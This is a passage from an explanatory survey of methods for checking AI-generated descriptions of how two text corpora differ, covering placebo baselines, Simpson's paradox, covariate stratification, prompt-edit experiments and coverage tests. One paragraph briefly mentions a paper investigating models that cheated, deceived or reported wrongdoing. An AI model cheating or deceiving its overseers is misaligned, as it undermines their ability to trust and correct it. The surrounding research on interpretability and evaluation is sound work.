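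But the fixed list beat the untrained model without a verifier, which came close for only 4 pairs even though it was given texts from both corpora. For another 21 pairs, the list produced a correlated description. A grader who counted those as correct would give the list a success rate of 57% without the proposer seeing any texts.

In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) used random splits for the same purpose. They planted differences in summaries of bills from the US Congress. The two corpora covered the same broad topics but different subtopics. For example, one corpus might have health bills about mental health and the other health bills about the drug industry. GPT-4.1 scored each description against the right answer, giving 1 point if they were the same, half a point if they were related and none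 otherwise.

Xu and colleagues drew 20 bills at random, split them arbitrarily into two halves and asked a language model what distinguished the halves, to see what a system could score without any real information. They also gave the model 20 bills that they had sorted correctly by subtopic, to see what it could score under ideal conditions. Finally, they tested HypotheSAEs and a model that read 100 bills from each corpus and listed the differences.

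In the first three settings below, only differences within social policy counted. The percentages show how many of the bills in each corpus were about social policy. The other bills were about government and the economy.

| Setting | Correctly sorted bills | HypotheSAEs | Random halves | Direct reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in A, 50% in B | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 35% in A, 65% in B | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
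| 20% in A, 80% in B | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Subtopics swap sides in 2011 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

Random halves scored between 0.28 and 0.42, although their labels carried no information. A description of almost any group of bills will mention some topic, and a related topic earns half a point. Xu and colleagues therefore describe this baseline as "not a pure lower bound". HypotheSAEs scored 0.38 in one setting, but random halves did just as well there, so that score does not show partial success. Even correctly sorted examples never scored above 0.75, so at least a quarter of the points were lost in the wording or the grading.

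Direct reading did worse than random halves in three of the four settings, but this doesn't show that reading the data made the model worse. The two prompts were different, and the one for random halves called for a single, very specific feature. The corpora in the second and third settings also had a larger difference that earned no credit. If 80% of one corpus is about social policy and 80% of the other is about government and the economy, a model that reports this describes the corpora correctly but doesn't give the benchmark's expected answer.

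The last row has the opposite problem: a false description could earn full marks. Before 2011, five subtopics appeared only in corpus A and five others only in corpus B. After 2011, the two groups swapped corpora. Over the whole period, each subtopic was equally common in both. If mental health was one of them, "corpus A is more often about mental health" would be false, but GPT-4.1 would have given it a point because it only compared the wording with the planted answer. Scores for similarity to a known answer therefore need to be reported with a held-out count, and AUCs with a person's check of the wording.

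A system that tests each candidate can return an empty list. Pope and colleagues came closest to testing this when their system returned an empty list for the model that had unlearned Harry Potter, on the Persona prompts. But the two models did differ, so this result doesn't measure how often the system reports differences that don't exist. A placebo test on two batches of responses from the same model would measure that. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with q = 0.05 should then return an empty list about 19 times in 20, if its assumptions hold.

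A list can also be empty because of the judge model. Pope and colleagues repeated their study of real changes with two other judges. For the unlearned model, their usual judge had confirmed 10 differences across the three sets of prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite confirmed one and GPT-5-nano confirmed two.

### Does the model describe the texts or its expectations?

A proposer that is given the source of each corpus may guess the difference instead of inferring it from the texts. Mixing the corpora, as Truetsch and colleagues did with images, tests whether the proposer still reports a difference that is no longer there. Swapping the labels tests more directly whether it relies on expectations about who wrote the texts.

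In the medical example, the group would swap the labels on the experts' and the model's answers. A proposer that relies on the texts should then report that the *model* more often states how certain its advice is. If it still attributes this to the experts, it is relying on prior expectations instead of the texts.

Counting how many held-out texts in each group fit the description would catch that mistake, because the description would have a validity of −0.21 under the swapped labels. Pope and colleagues found that some of their descriptions were unclear about the direction of the difference or had it backwards. This happened mostly on TruthfulQA, where the proposer sometimes described the kinds of mistakes each model made. The judge could still tell the models apart but assigned them the wrong way round, which gave an AUC below 0.5. Their test accepts only values above 0.5, so it discarded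 these descriptions, which avoided false claims but also lost whatever real differences lay behind them.

Counting can't detect when the proposer's associations with the labels affect which differences it suggests. Suppose the experts typed quickly and made more spelling mistakes than the model. A proposer that associates experts with careful writing might never suggest this difference, so nobody would test it. With the labels swapped, the same proposer might suggest it readily. The group could therefore run the proposer with both labelings and test every candidate from both lists against the true labels.

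The planted-difference tests reveal little about this problem, because they mostly use neutral names such as "group 1", "Corpus A" and "Model 2". Neutral names are good for measuring how well a system reads, but in realistic use the proposer is often told who wrote what, as it was in Zhong and colleagues' 2023 prompts for realistic problems. To get relevant candidates without inviting guesses, a group could state the goal but hide the sources, for example by asking how two sets of medical answers differ in the advice they give.

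## Is the described difference the one that matters, or only correlated with it?

A reliable judge can confirm that a description holds for new texts even though it names a property that only correlates with the difference someone wanted to understand. The way people collect a dataset often creates such correlations. On SUBJ, for example, a model can seem to recognise subjective sentences when it only recognises film reviews. Zhong and colleagues let the dataset's users decide whether sounding like a review is close enough to being subjective.

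Their 2022 system also found a shortcut in MNLI, a dataset that tests whether models can identify, for example, whether a premise implies or contradicts a second sentence. The answer should depend on both sentences. But when Zhong and colleagues gave their system only the second sentences, it reported that the contradicting ones more often contained a negative statement. Other researchers had already found in 2018 that some models predict a contradiction whenever the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never". Such a model would wrongly label "The clinic does not open on Sundays" as contradicting the premise "The clinic is closed on Sundays".

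Ordinary held-out tests don't reveal these shortcuts, because a shortcut works just as well on new texts from the same source. The spam classifier that rejected ten research messages because of their links was 99% accurate on messages from its own dataset.

The descriptions of all three datasets are true and useful to anyone looking for flaws in the data. They mislead only people who take them as findings about subjectivity, contradiction or spam.

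### When both subgroups point the other way

In the medical example, the experts and the model answered the same 1,000 questions. Suppose instead that they had answered different questions, mostly hard ones for the experts and mostly easy ones for the model. The table shows how many answers state how certain the advice is.

| | Expert answers | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 540 of 900 (60%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
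| Easy questions | 10 of 100 (10%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
| All questions | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |

Overall, the experts state their certainty 55% of the time and the model 25%. But on hard and easy questions alike, the experts do so 10 percentage points less often than the model. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because both groups state their certainty 50 points more often on hard questions, which make up 90% of the experts' questions but only 10% of the model's. The difference in questions adds (0.9 − 0.1) × 50 = 40 points to the experts' overall rate relative to the model's, and the difference in behaviour subtracts 10, which leaves a gap of 30.

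A held-out test would easily confirm the misleading description, because its validity of 0.30 is about 14 standard errors above zero. New answers collected in the same way would give a similar figure, even with a perfect judge.

A reward based on the overall figure would teach the model to state how certain it is more often, although it already does so more often than the experts on both kinds of question. On easy questions, the model's rate would rise from 20% towards 100%, while the experts' rate is 10%. The experts' answers better support a criterion about when to state certainty, since the experts do so six times as often on hard questions as on easy ones.

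The overall figure still correctly describes what someone would find by reading the two corpora. To learn how the experts and the model would treat the same questions, the research group should give hard and easy questions equal weight on both sides. With that weighting, the experts state their certainty in 35% of answers and the model in 45%, a difference of 10 points (95% confidence interval about 4 to 16).

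Researchers should not hold every factor fixed. If experts write longer answers partly because they explain how certain they are, comparing only answers of equal length would remove some of the difference the researchers want to measure.

### Searching for differences within groups

Someone who already suspects that question difficulty matters can make such a table by hand. Xu and colleagues wanted to use such suspicions earlier, while a system is still looking for differences. They cite a study of political speech in which talk of national parks predicted a speaker's party. The issue isn't inherently partisan, but public land is unevenly spread across the states. A system that compares all the speeches at once could easily report talk of national parks as a difference between the parties.

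Xu and colleagues' approach, *conditional hypothesis generation*, builds on HypotheSAEs, which selects features with the lasso. The researcher adds one or more *covariates*, known facts about each text such as its topic or date. These divide the texts into *strata*, groups with the same covariate values. The approach changes only the selection step of HypotheSAEs, and Xu and colleagues propose two ways to change it.

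The first is to add *interaction terms*. The standard model predicts the corpus from a weighted sum of the features, Zβ. The extended version uses

Zβ + Cδ + Σₚ (Z ⊙ Cₚ)γₚ

where C holds the covariates and Z ⊙ Cₚ multiplies every feature by the p-th covariate. If the covariate is 1 for hard questions and 0 for easy ones, the product for "states certainty" is nonzero only for hard questions, so the feature can have a different weight there. The method ranks each feature by its largest weight, ignoring the sign. A feature can therefore qualify because it matters in one stratum, even if its overall effect is zero. The weights δ account for the experts having more hard questions, and the method never turns them into hypotheses.

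The second is *demeaning*, which subtracts the stratum's average from each feature and from the corpus label. The label here is 1 for experts and 0 for the model. Among the 1,000 answers to hard questions, 90% come from experts and 61% state their certainty. For an expert answer that states its certainty, the label therefore changes from 1 to 0.10 and the feature from 1 to 0.39. These values show only how the answer differs from the average answer to a hard question. In a simple regression that predicts the label from this feature, demeaning changes the slope from +0.31 to −0.05. The new slope has the same sign as the comparisons within each stratum.

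Xu and colleagues combine demeaning with *reweighting*, which gives every stratum the same total weight. If only 100 of the 2,000 answers were about pregnancy, each of those would count 19 times as much as any other answer. This makes a difference that exists only in the pregnancy answers more likely to be selected, but it also makes a coincidence in those answers more likely to be selected.

Interaction terms greatly enlarge the search because 256 features and three covariates produce 768 products. A product is nonzero only if the text belongs to the stratum and has the feature, so estimates for a rare stratum may rest on a handful of texts. Demeaning relies on the difference having the same direction in every stratum, as it does in the table above, where the experts trail on both kinds of question. If they led by 20 points on hard questions and trailed by 20 on easy ones, the two differences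 could cancel out, and only interaction terms would reveal them.

Xu and colleagues tested the methods on the congressional bills with planted differences. In three settings, only differences within social policy counted, and the covariates identified the social-policy topics. In the fourth, the covariates identified the period (before or after 2011). The scores again measure similarity to the planted differences.

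| Method | 50% of corpus A is social policy | 35% | 20% | Subtopics swap in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs, no covariates | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Interaction terms | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Demeaning | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Demeaning and reweighting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Direct reading | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Direct reading, with covariates | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

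As social-policy bills became rarer in corpus A, the score for direct reading fell from 0.323 to 0.127 and then to 0.067. Labelling each bill with its covariates and prompting the language model to look within strata made little difference. Changing the number of bills or using a newer model did not consistently improve the score.

Demeaning with reweighting scored about as well as a model that received correctly sorted examples. Some of this success comes from how Xu and colleagues defined the strata. Each of the three social-policy topics was a stratum of 400 bills, while the other 1,200 bills formed a single stratum. Weighting the four strata equally therefore gave social policy three quarters of the total weight. The researcher is supposed to have this kind of control, but badly chosen covariates would influence the search just as strongly.

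Interaction terms did worse than using no covariates in the first three settings, but they were the only method to improve on HypotheSAEs when the subtopics swapped. Even then, the output is only a property, such as "is about mental health services". Someone has to count how often it appears in each corpus, separately for each period, to find out which corpus it describes and when.

There is less evidence from real data. Xu and colleagues compared maths lessons in which teachers dealt well or badly with students' mistakes, using classroom discipline as the covariate. Without the covariate, the system listed routine tasks, such as handing out papers, as a difference. Adding the covariate removed that hypothesis, and the new list included students explaining concepts to one another. Across this dataset and one of speeches in Congress, experts rated the hypotheses unique to the covariate method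 as more helpful, with an average of 3.10 against 2.50 on a five-point scale. But each average covers only five hypotheses, with two raters per dataset.

### What an experiment adds

Stratifying can only adjust for factors that someone has recorded. Even then, the experts' "hard" questions might be harder than the model's. Giving both sides the same questions removes this problem because the questions then match in every property, including unrecorded ones.

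Pairing answers by question doesn't remove differences in how the two sides produced them. In the version of the example with the "How sure are you?" box, every expert had the box and the model never did. Stratifying by the box doesn't help, because no stratum contains answers from both sides. The group could instead remove the box for a randomly chosen half of the experts. If those experts stated their certainty in 41% of answers while the others stayed at 62%, the box would account for the entire gap between the experts and the model.

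Datasets of human preferences have a similar limit. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If paired responses never differ in whether they state their certainty, the annotators' choices can't show whether they value it. To find out, someone would have to write responses that do differ.

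Researchers can also change one property of a text and hold the rest fixed, as Zhong and colleagues did when they removed links from their messages. This tests whether the property affects a particular decision. Comparing existing messages can't establish that on its own, because messages with links may also differ in length, subject or tone.

### Predicting what an edit will do

If a description names the real cause of a behaviour, it should help someone predict what happens when that cause is removed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built CHIVE, which automatically runs such tests on language models. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script with a function, randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole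 numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example by giving it as 2 to 9. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", 1 of 30 responses had the error.

CHIVE works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. A second model looks for an unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses, and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it.
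3. An investigating model edits the prompt to test possible causes, usually 10 to 15 times. After each edit, it collects 30 new responses, and a separate judge applies the original question to them.
4. Another judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

The question is fixed before the experiments begin, so the investigator can't redefine the behaviour to suit its explanation. Karvonen and colleagues still rely on the measured effects of the edits rather than treating the explanations as correct answers, since many explanations are probably partly wrong or miss important causes.

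They build a prediction test from these effects. Each item claims that a particular edit changes the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out the cases in between. The false claims also sound plausible, because they come from edits that the investigator thought worth testing.

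Karvonen and colleagues used this test to evaluate tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original exchange and estimated whether each claim was true. Giving it the output of any of three such tools didn't improve its predictions. The outputs nearly always described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. For one tool, a judge found that the output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where the feature did cause the behaviour. The predictor had to guess at causes from concepts that appeared near each other, much like a reader of corpus descriptions.

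CHIVE explains a behaviour on one prompt at a time. The randomNum experiment doesn't show how often misleading names cause errors across a whole dataset, so it complements counting rather than replacing it.

### Making the examples instead of finding them

Malladi, Menon and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Differences Between Model Pairs in Natural Language through Sample Learning*, also judge explanations by the predictions they allow. Their system, SLED, describes when two classifiers agree and disagree. It synthesises inputs, so it needs only ten real examples.

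SLED starts from a random point in embedding space and adjusts it in small steps until the two classifiers give different answers. A penalty keeps the point close to the real examples. SLED repeats this to get a set of points where the classifiers disagree and another where they agree. For text, it then replaces each point with the nearest sentence from a collection written by a language model. A language model then describes how the two sets of sentences differ. One such explanation says that two hate-speech classifiers disagree about texts that express frustration, sarcasm or ironic criticism, and agree about respectful, constructive ones.

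To test the explanations, Malladi and colleagues had a language model use them to predict whether the classifiers would agree on new texts. The classifiers agreed on half the test texts, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The predictions were right 67% of the time with SLED's explanations and 57% with explanations from a language model that had access to the classifiers' training data. On the examples used to write the explanations, the figures were 77% and 59%. Ten people with a computing background were right 63.5% of the time using SLED's explanations, so the explanations were informative but left many cases unexplained.

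On tasks that used tables of data instead of text, removing the penalty lowered accuracy on new cases from about 72% to 52%, barely better than guessing. The classifiers still disagreed about the synthetic examples, but those examples no longer resembled real data.

Synthetic examples don't remove confounds by themselves. The sentences on which the hate-speech classifiers disagree may be longer or more political as well as more sarcastic, and SLED doesn't vary these properties one at a time. Testing whether sarcasm causes the disagreement would still require rewriting sarcastic sentences without the sarcasm and checking whether the classifiers then agree.

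### When an edit changes more than intended

*Why did my model do that?* describes investigations of models that cheated, deceived or reported wrongdoing. Editing the prompt or the environment was by far the most effective way to check an explanation in these cases, but the paper warns that it can be hard to know what an edit really changes.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they only paraphrased one sentence in each question, it changed its answer in 14.1% of cases. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so most of the apparent gender effect could be a reaction to any change in wording. Without the paraphrase test, researchers could easily have mistaken the first result for strong evidence that gender influences the model's diagnoses.

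They therefore recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text, because larger paraphrases change more answers. For one question about treatment, the rate of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered tokens rose from 5% to 60%.

Yang and colleagues applied this standard to an earlier study, which had reported that a patient's gender and writing style influence models' advice. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all of them tests of more expressive language on the smaller of two models. Repeating the same question to measure the model's own randomness was too weak a comparison. Of 24 effects, 14 exceeded that randomness, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

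Some effects do meet the standard. In a test with biographies of professors and nurses, changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds that Qwen3 32B assigned to "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. The model's probabilities were usually far from 50%, so its final answer rarely changed, and counting changed answers would have made the bias look negligible. A paraphrase can alter the meaning of a medical case, which would make the comparison too strict, so a gender effect that doesn't meet the standard may still be real.

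CHIVE partly guards against this problem. One judge flags edits that change several things at once, and an agent redoes each edit from a written description to check that the effect recurs. Each filter keeps about 90% of the claims. In the randomNum case, the investigator also tried other names. "Upper" and "lower" produced the error too, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of words. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reuses CHIVE and keeps another of the original system's precautions. The model that describes an edit isn't shown the edit's effect, so it can't hint at the result.

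Another remedy is to make the same unintended changes on both sides of the comparison. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) study *reward models*, which score responses during training. They use a language model to add or remove a property and then measure how the score changes. But the language model also tidies up the text. One film review full of typos began with a vowel and scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Beginning with a vowel therefore appears to lower the score by two points.

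Reber and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o rewrite the text a second time to restore the property. For a text y that originally has the property, the estimated effect is

R(property removed, then restored) − R(property removed)

where R is the reward model's score. Both versions have now been through GPT-4o, so neither contains the typos. The second rewrite also scored −5.6, which gives an effect of zero. When Reber and colleagues added typos to more and more words in reviews that began with a vowel, this estimate stayed near zero, while the estimate from a single rewrite drifted further from it.

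For existing reward models, comparing the scores of long and short responses made length look much more important than rewriting responses twice did. Part of these models' well-known "length bias" may therefore come from other properties of long responses.

The unintended changes cancel out only if they are the same whether the rewrite adds or removes the property, and if their effect on the score doesn't depend on that property. Typos meet the first condition because GPT-4o corrects them in both cases. Length may not meet it, because adding a statement of certainty to a medical answer usually makes the answer longer and removing one makes it shorter. Even after two rewrites, the group could therefore mistake the effect of length on the score for the effect of stating certainty.

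## How much of the difference does the description leave out?

A true, relevant and even causally correct description can still leave out the largest difference between two corpora. *Coverage* is the share of the real difference that a description accounts for. Researchers have no complete list of differences to check a description against, so they estimate coverage by testing how much a judge can do with the description alone.

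### Sorting texts with only the description

In a *reconstruction test*, a judge uses the description to sort new, unlabelled texts into the two corpora. The researchers also train a classifier on labelled texts and have it sort the same new texts. The classifier's score roughly indicates how much the texts reveal about their source, and the judge's score indicates how much of that the description conveys.

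Suppose the medical group has a list of five descriptions. A judge with only this list sorts 65% of new answers correctly, the classifier sorts 85% correctly, and guessing would get 50%. The list therefore captures

(65 − 50) / (85 − 50) = 15/35 ≈ 43%

of the classifier's advantage over guessing, and misses the other 57%.

The 57% is a rough lower bound on what is missing, because the classifier probably misses some differences too. If a better one reached 92%, the missing share would rise to 64%. The bound is rough because it also depends on the judge. A judge who misapplies the list will make it look less complete than it is. But a judge who knows that one corpus came from a language model may recognise a chatbot's style without any list. If that judge sorts 58% of the answers correctly with no list, the list has added only 7 of the 27 points between that score and the classifier's, or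 26%. The group should also run the test without the list, or give the corpora neutral names.

High coverage doesn't show that a list of differences is complete. Suppose every expert answer still contains the heading "How sure are you?" from the form, and no other answer does. The description "contains that heading" would sort every answer correctly and get 100% coverage, even if there were many other differences.

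Some of what is missing may also be impossible to put into words. A classifier can add up many faint cues, such as slightly more commas or slightly fewer uses of "however". A hundred independent cues that each sort 52% of the answers correctly would together sort about 66% correctly, as well as the five descriptions do. Listing all hundred would make a useless description, and some might have no name. The test can't show whether the missing differences are impossible to describe or just haven't been described yet.

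### Compressing preferences into principles

Datasets of human preferences suit this kind of test. Each prompt comes with a response that someone chose and one that they rejected, so the chosen and rejected responses form two corpora with the same prompts. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treated the description of such a dataset as a compression problem. In constitutional AI, a training method, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles called a constitution. Findeis and colleagues worked backwards from the judgments to the list. They looked for the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximises

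agreement(people's choices, a language model's choices when it follows c)

where agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the choices match. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. A language model receives one pair at a time, along with the human choice, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The system groups principles with similar embeddings.
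3. It keeps one random principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair, and either picks a response or marks the principle as not relevant.
5. The system drops principles that don't help and those relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It keeps the n principles with the most right picks minus wrong picks.

Testing and filtering mattered most. Without the last two steps, performance fell on all four datasets on which the researchers tried this.

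The first tests used three synthetic datasets of 30 pairs each, made from known principles. In one, the preferred answers followed arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs and lemon over raspberry ice cream. In another, they were truthful, helpful and polite, and the third reversed those choices. The constitutions often came close to the original principles, and they improved the model's agreement with the arbitrary and reversed datasets. The model already agreed with most of the choices in the truthful dataset without a constitution, so there was little room for improvement.

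On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs that four people had each judged, GPT-4o again did about as well without a constitution as with one. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed all the labels. With constitutions derived from 65 pairs, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed labels on 65 other pairs, compared with 27% without a constitution. When they used 324 pairs to derive the constitutions and 324 to test them, the figures were 61% and 34%.

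This large improvement may reflect how readily GPT-4o follows instructions more than it reflects the constitutions' coverage. Always choosing the opposite of GPT-4o's usual choice would have matched 73% of the reversed labels. The instruction "choose the worse answer" could therefore have beaten the constitutions, though a reader would learn almost nothing from it about what the labels reward. The result also depends on the judge, since GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

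Findeis and colleagues ran two further experiments to look for differences between people. From Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, they picked two users who had made 9 and 12 choices. A constitution of three principles improved agreement with the user it came from, but not with the other user. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, they compared people born in two regions. One group had liked the model Mistral 7B unusually well, and its constitutions favoured concise answers, while the other had disliked Llama 2 7B, and its constitutions often favoured more detail.

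These samples were too small to set any pairs aside for testing, so the results show only that the constitutions fit the choices they came from. If 100 principles were no better than a coin flip at predicting each choice, about two would still match at least eight of nine choices.

Findeis and colleagues also warn that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well. In the medical example, suppose the experts who state their certainty nearly always cite a study too. A list with either habit would sort almost the same answers correctly, so the reconstruction test couldn't show which list was better. To find out, the group would need answers that show only one of the two habits.

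### Predicting one model from another

A good reconstruction score can also come from information other than the description. In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) compared pairs of small classifiers that make predictions from tables of data, such as whether a blood donor will give again. A language model receives a sample of inputs with both classifiers' outputs and describes how the two differ. A judge then receives the description, new inputs and one classifier's outputs, and has to predict the other classifier's outputs.

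The paper reports up to 80% accuracy for pairs that disagree on 20% to 25% of cases. But a judge that ignored the description and copied the outputs it was given would be right 75% to 80% of the time.

The separate results for agreements and disagreements are more informative. For one kind of classifier on the blood-donor data, the judge using accounts by Gemini 2.0 Flash was right in 64% of the cases where the two classifiers disagreed and 83% of those where they agreed. Since there were only two possible outputs, the judge departed from the output it was given in 64% of the cases where it should have and 17% of those where it shouldn't have. The accounts clearly contained information about where the classifiers differ, but agreements were much more common than disagreements, so the unnecessary departures cancelled out nearly all the benefit.

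Doda and colleagues got better results for decision trees, which predict by following a series of explicit rules. When Gemini also received the rules, the judge was right in 75% of disagreements and 94% of agreements. The judge's overall accuracy was 90%, well above what copying would achieve.

### How much a few features recover

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues estimated coverage for much larger preference datasets. For each pair of responses, they subtracted one embedding from the other, then trained a sparse autoencoder to represent this difference with 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. They used the features to predict which response people had chosen, and compared these predictions with those of a reward model trained on the same choices. The table gives the AUC of each method.

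| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over chance that the features recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

On average, the features recover 67% of the reward model's gain. The figure for HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, is low mostly because the full embeddings also did poorly there, and no list of features derived from them could be expected to do much better. Movva and colleagues suspect that part of the gap concerns whether a response is correct for its prompt, which is hard to tell from the response alone.

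However, the 67% applies to the numerical features, not their names. A language model tested the names by judging which response in a pair fitted each one better. Across seven datasets, these judgments had an average correlation of only 0.33 with the features, and the name's fit was statistically significant for about 20 of the 32 features. A judge given only the names might therefore recover much less than 67%.

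Movva and colleagues also compared the features with the written explanations that some Community Alignment annotators gave for their choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the four features active for the corresponding pair. The figure was 33.3% for four random inactive features, so some of the matches probably occurred because the features were broad enough to fit many explanations.

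Even an incomplete list can reveal an important preference. The strongest one on Chatbot Arena was against refusals. Responses that refused a request won 31 percentage points less often than others of similar length. In the pairs where refusal featured most strongly, the refused requests were typically toxic and the other response often complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the top 1,000 pairs by this feature and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no loss on other tests.

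They also ran Inverse Constitutional AI on five of the datasets. None of its ten principles for Chatbot Arena mentioned the preference for unsafe responses. Refusals occurred in 16% of the pairs, so the 10% cutoff probably doesn't explain the omission. The method tends to produce broad principles, such as answering with creativity and clarity, which may hide more specific ones.

Movva and colleagues tested whether their method and Inverse Constitutional AI complement each other by putting ten features from each into a single regression for each dataset. Across all the datasets, 34 of the 50 features from their method and 21 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI were still significant, so each method found preferences that the other had missed. Running a second method can therefore reveal gaps in the first, although both can miss the same thing.

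### Where the information gets lost

A low score doesn't reveal which step of a system lost the information. For HypotheSAEs, their earlier system, Movva and colleagues therefore measured predictive performance after every step. They started with the embeddings, then used all the features, then the 20 selected features and finally the 20 written hypotheses. The main loss occurred at a different step in each dataset:

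- For news headlines, AUC fell by 0.08 when features replaced the embeddings. A larger dictionary of features didn't help, perhaps because there were only about 14,000 headlines to learn from.
- For speeches in Congress, the only loss came from reducing 4,096 features to 20. This suggests that the parties' speeches differ in more than 20 ways.
- For restaurant reviews, most of the loss came from replacing the features with written hypotheses. R², the share of the variation in star ratings that the predictions explain, fell by 0.06.

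They then tested how much the choice of names matters. For each of the 20 restaurant features, they generated ten names and compared the best-fitting with the worst-fitting. R² was 0.76 with the best names and 0.61 with the worst. For example, one feature was about billing disputes and refunds. A name that described this directly had an R² of 0.10 on its own, while a vaguer name about management responding to a complaint had 0.003.

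### Covering the texts instead of the labels

Sorting tests only measure whether a description reveals which corpus a text came from. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, used a more demanding kind of reconstruction, in which the description has to help a language model predict the texts themselves. They measured this with *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts the words of a text better. For a dataset D of N texts, they minimised

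PPL(D | φ) = (1/N) · Σ PPL(xₙ | φ(xₙ))

where φ(xₙ) lists the predicates that are true of text xₙ. GPT-4o compares each text with five others and proposes five predicates. The system removes near-duplicates and any predicate that holds for less than 5% of the texts. It then builds the list one predicate at a time, always adding the one that lowers the average perplexity most.

The researchers tested this on encyclopedia entries, news articles and product reviews with known categories. To get close to its best performance, their list needed half as many predicates as a list GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt.

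This method measures how well a description covers a dataset, not how well it covers the difference between two. A predicate can help predict the texts in both corpora equally well, so someone comparing the corpora would still have to count how often it holds in each. The method also probably favours properties that affect many words. For example, knowing the topic of a medical answer helps predict most of its sentences, while knowing that it gives a dangerous dose might help predict only one number.

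Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give an explicit formula for coverage. A language model lists reasons for choosing one option over another, such as one film over another, and condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "emotional depth". The system then finds a direction in embedding space for each dimension. Coverage is

tr(VᵀCV) / tr(C)

where C describes how the embeddings of two random options differ, V holds the directions after the system has made them perpendicular, and tr adds up the variance. The result is the share of all the variation between options that lies along the named directions.

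The named directions captured about 15% of the variance for moral dilemmas, 15% for films, 17% for wines and 6% for language models' responses. No list of 10 or 15 directions could reach 100%, so the researchers compared theirs with the directions that capture the most variance, whether or not anyone could name them. The named directions captured 47% to 58% as much variance as those directions for dilemmas, films and wines, but only 14% as much for language models' responses.

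By this measure, the descriptions leave out more than 80% of the variation. Wojtowicz and colleagues also had about 900 people choose between films or between actions in a moral dilemma. The named directions predicted film choices as well as the highest-variance directions did, and predicted dilemma choices better. Much of the variation they leave out must therefore have had little to do with what people chose.

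### Rare differences, repetition and length

Coverage barely reflects rare differences, however important they are. For example, the question about pregnancy appears in only 20 expert answers and no model answers. Adding it to the list would improve the judge's accuracy by at most about one percentage point, which is less than 3% of the classifier's 35-point advantage over guessing. Both the 5% and the 10% cutoffs would remove it. An even rarer behaviour can be almost absent from the texts, as with the model that had learned to assume its user was a woman.

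The group could look for such differences where they are most likely to occur. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions come from patients who might be pregnant, and the 20 expert answers that ask about pregnancy all respond to these. On those 50 questions, 40% of the expert answers and none of the other answers ask about pregnancy, so a judge using only the description would sort 70% of the answers correctly. For more common differences, the group could read the answers that the classifier sorts correctly but the judge doesn't. VibeCheck does something similar when it sends misclassified pairs back to its proposer.

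Repetition makes a list look more complete than it is. The group could remove one description and repeat the test to find out what it contributes. But if the list contains two paraphrases of the same description, removing either one changes the score little, even if removing both would lower the score by ten points. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure overlap by calculating how much of each dimension's variation the others don't predict. The average was 84% to 90% for dilemmas, films and wines, but only 54% for language models' responses, where the dimensions included conciseness, structure and clarity. They calculated this after making the directions perpendicular, which removes some overlap, so the percentages may understate how much the names overlap.

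Repeating a principle can even raise a reconstruction score, although it adds no new information. When Findeis and colleagues left duplicates in their constitutions, agreement rose on two of the four datasets they tried. They suggest that repetition may help when the model is strongly biased against a principle.

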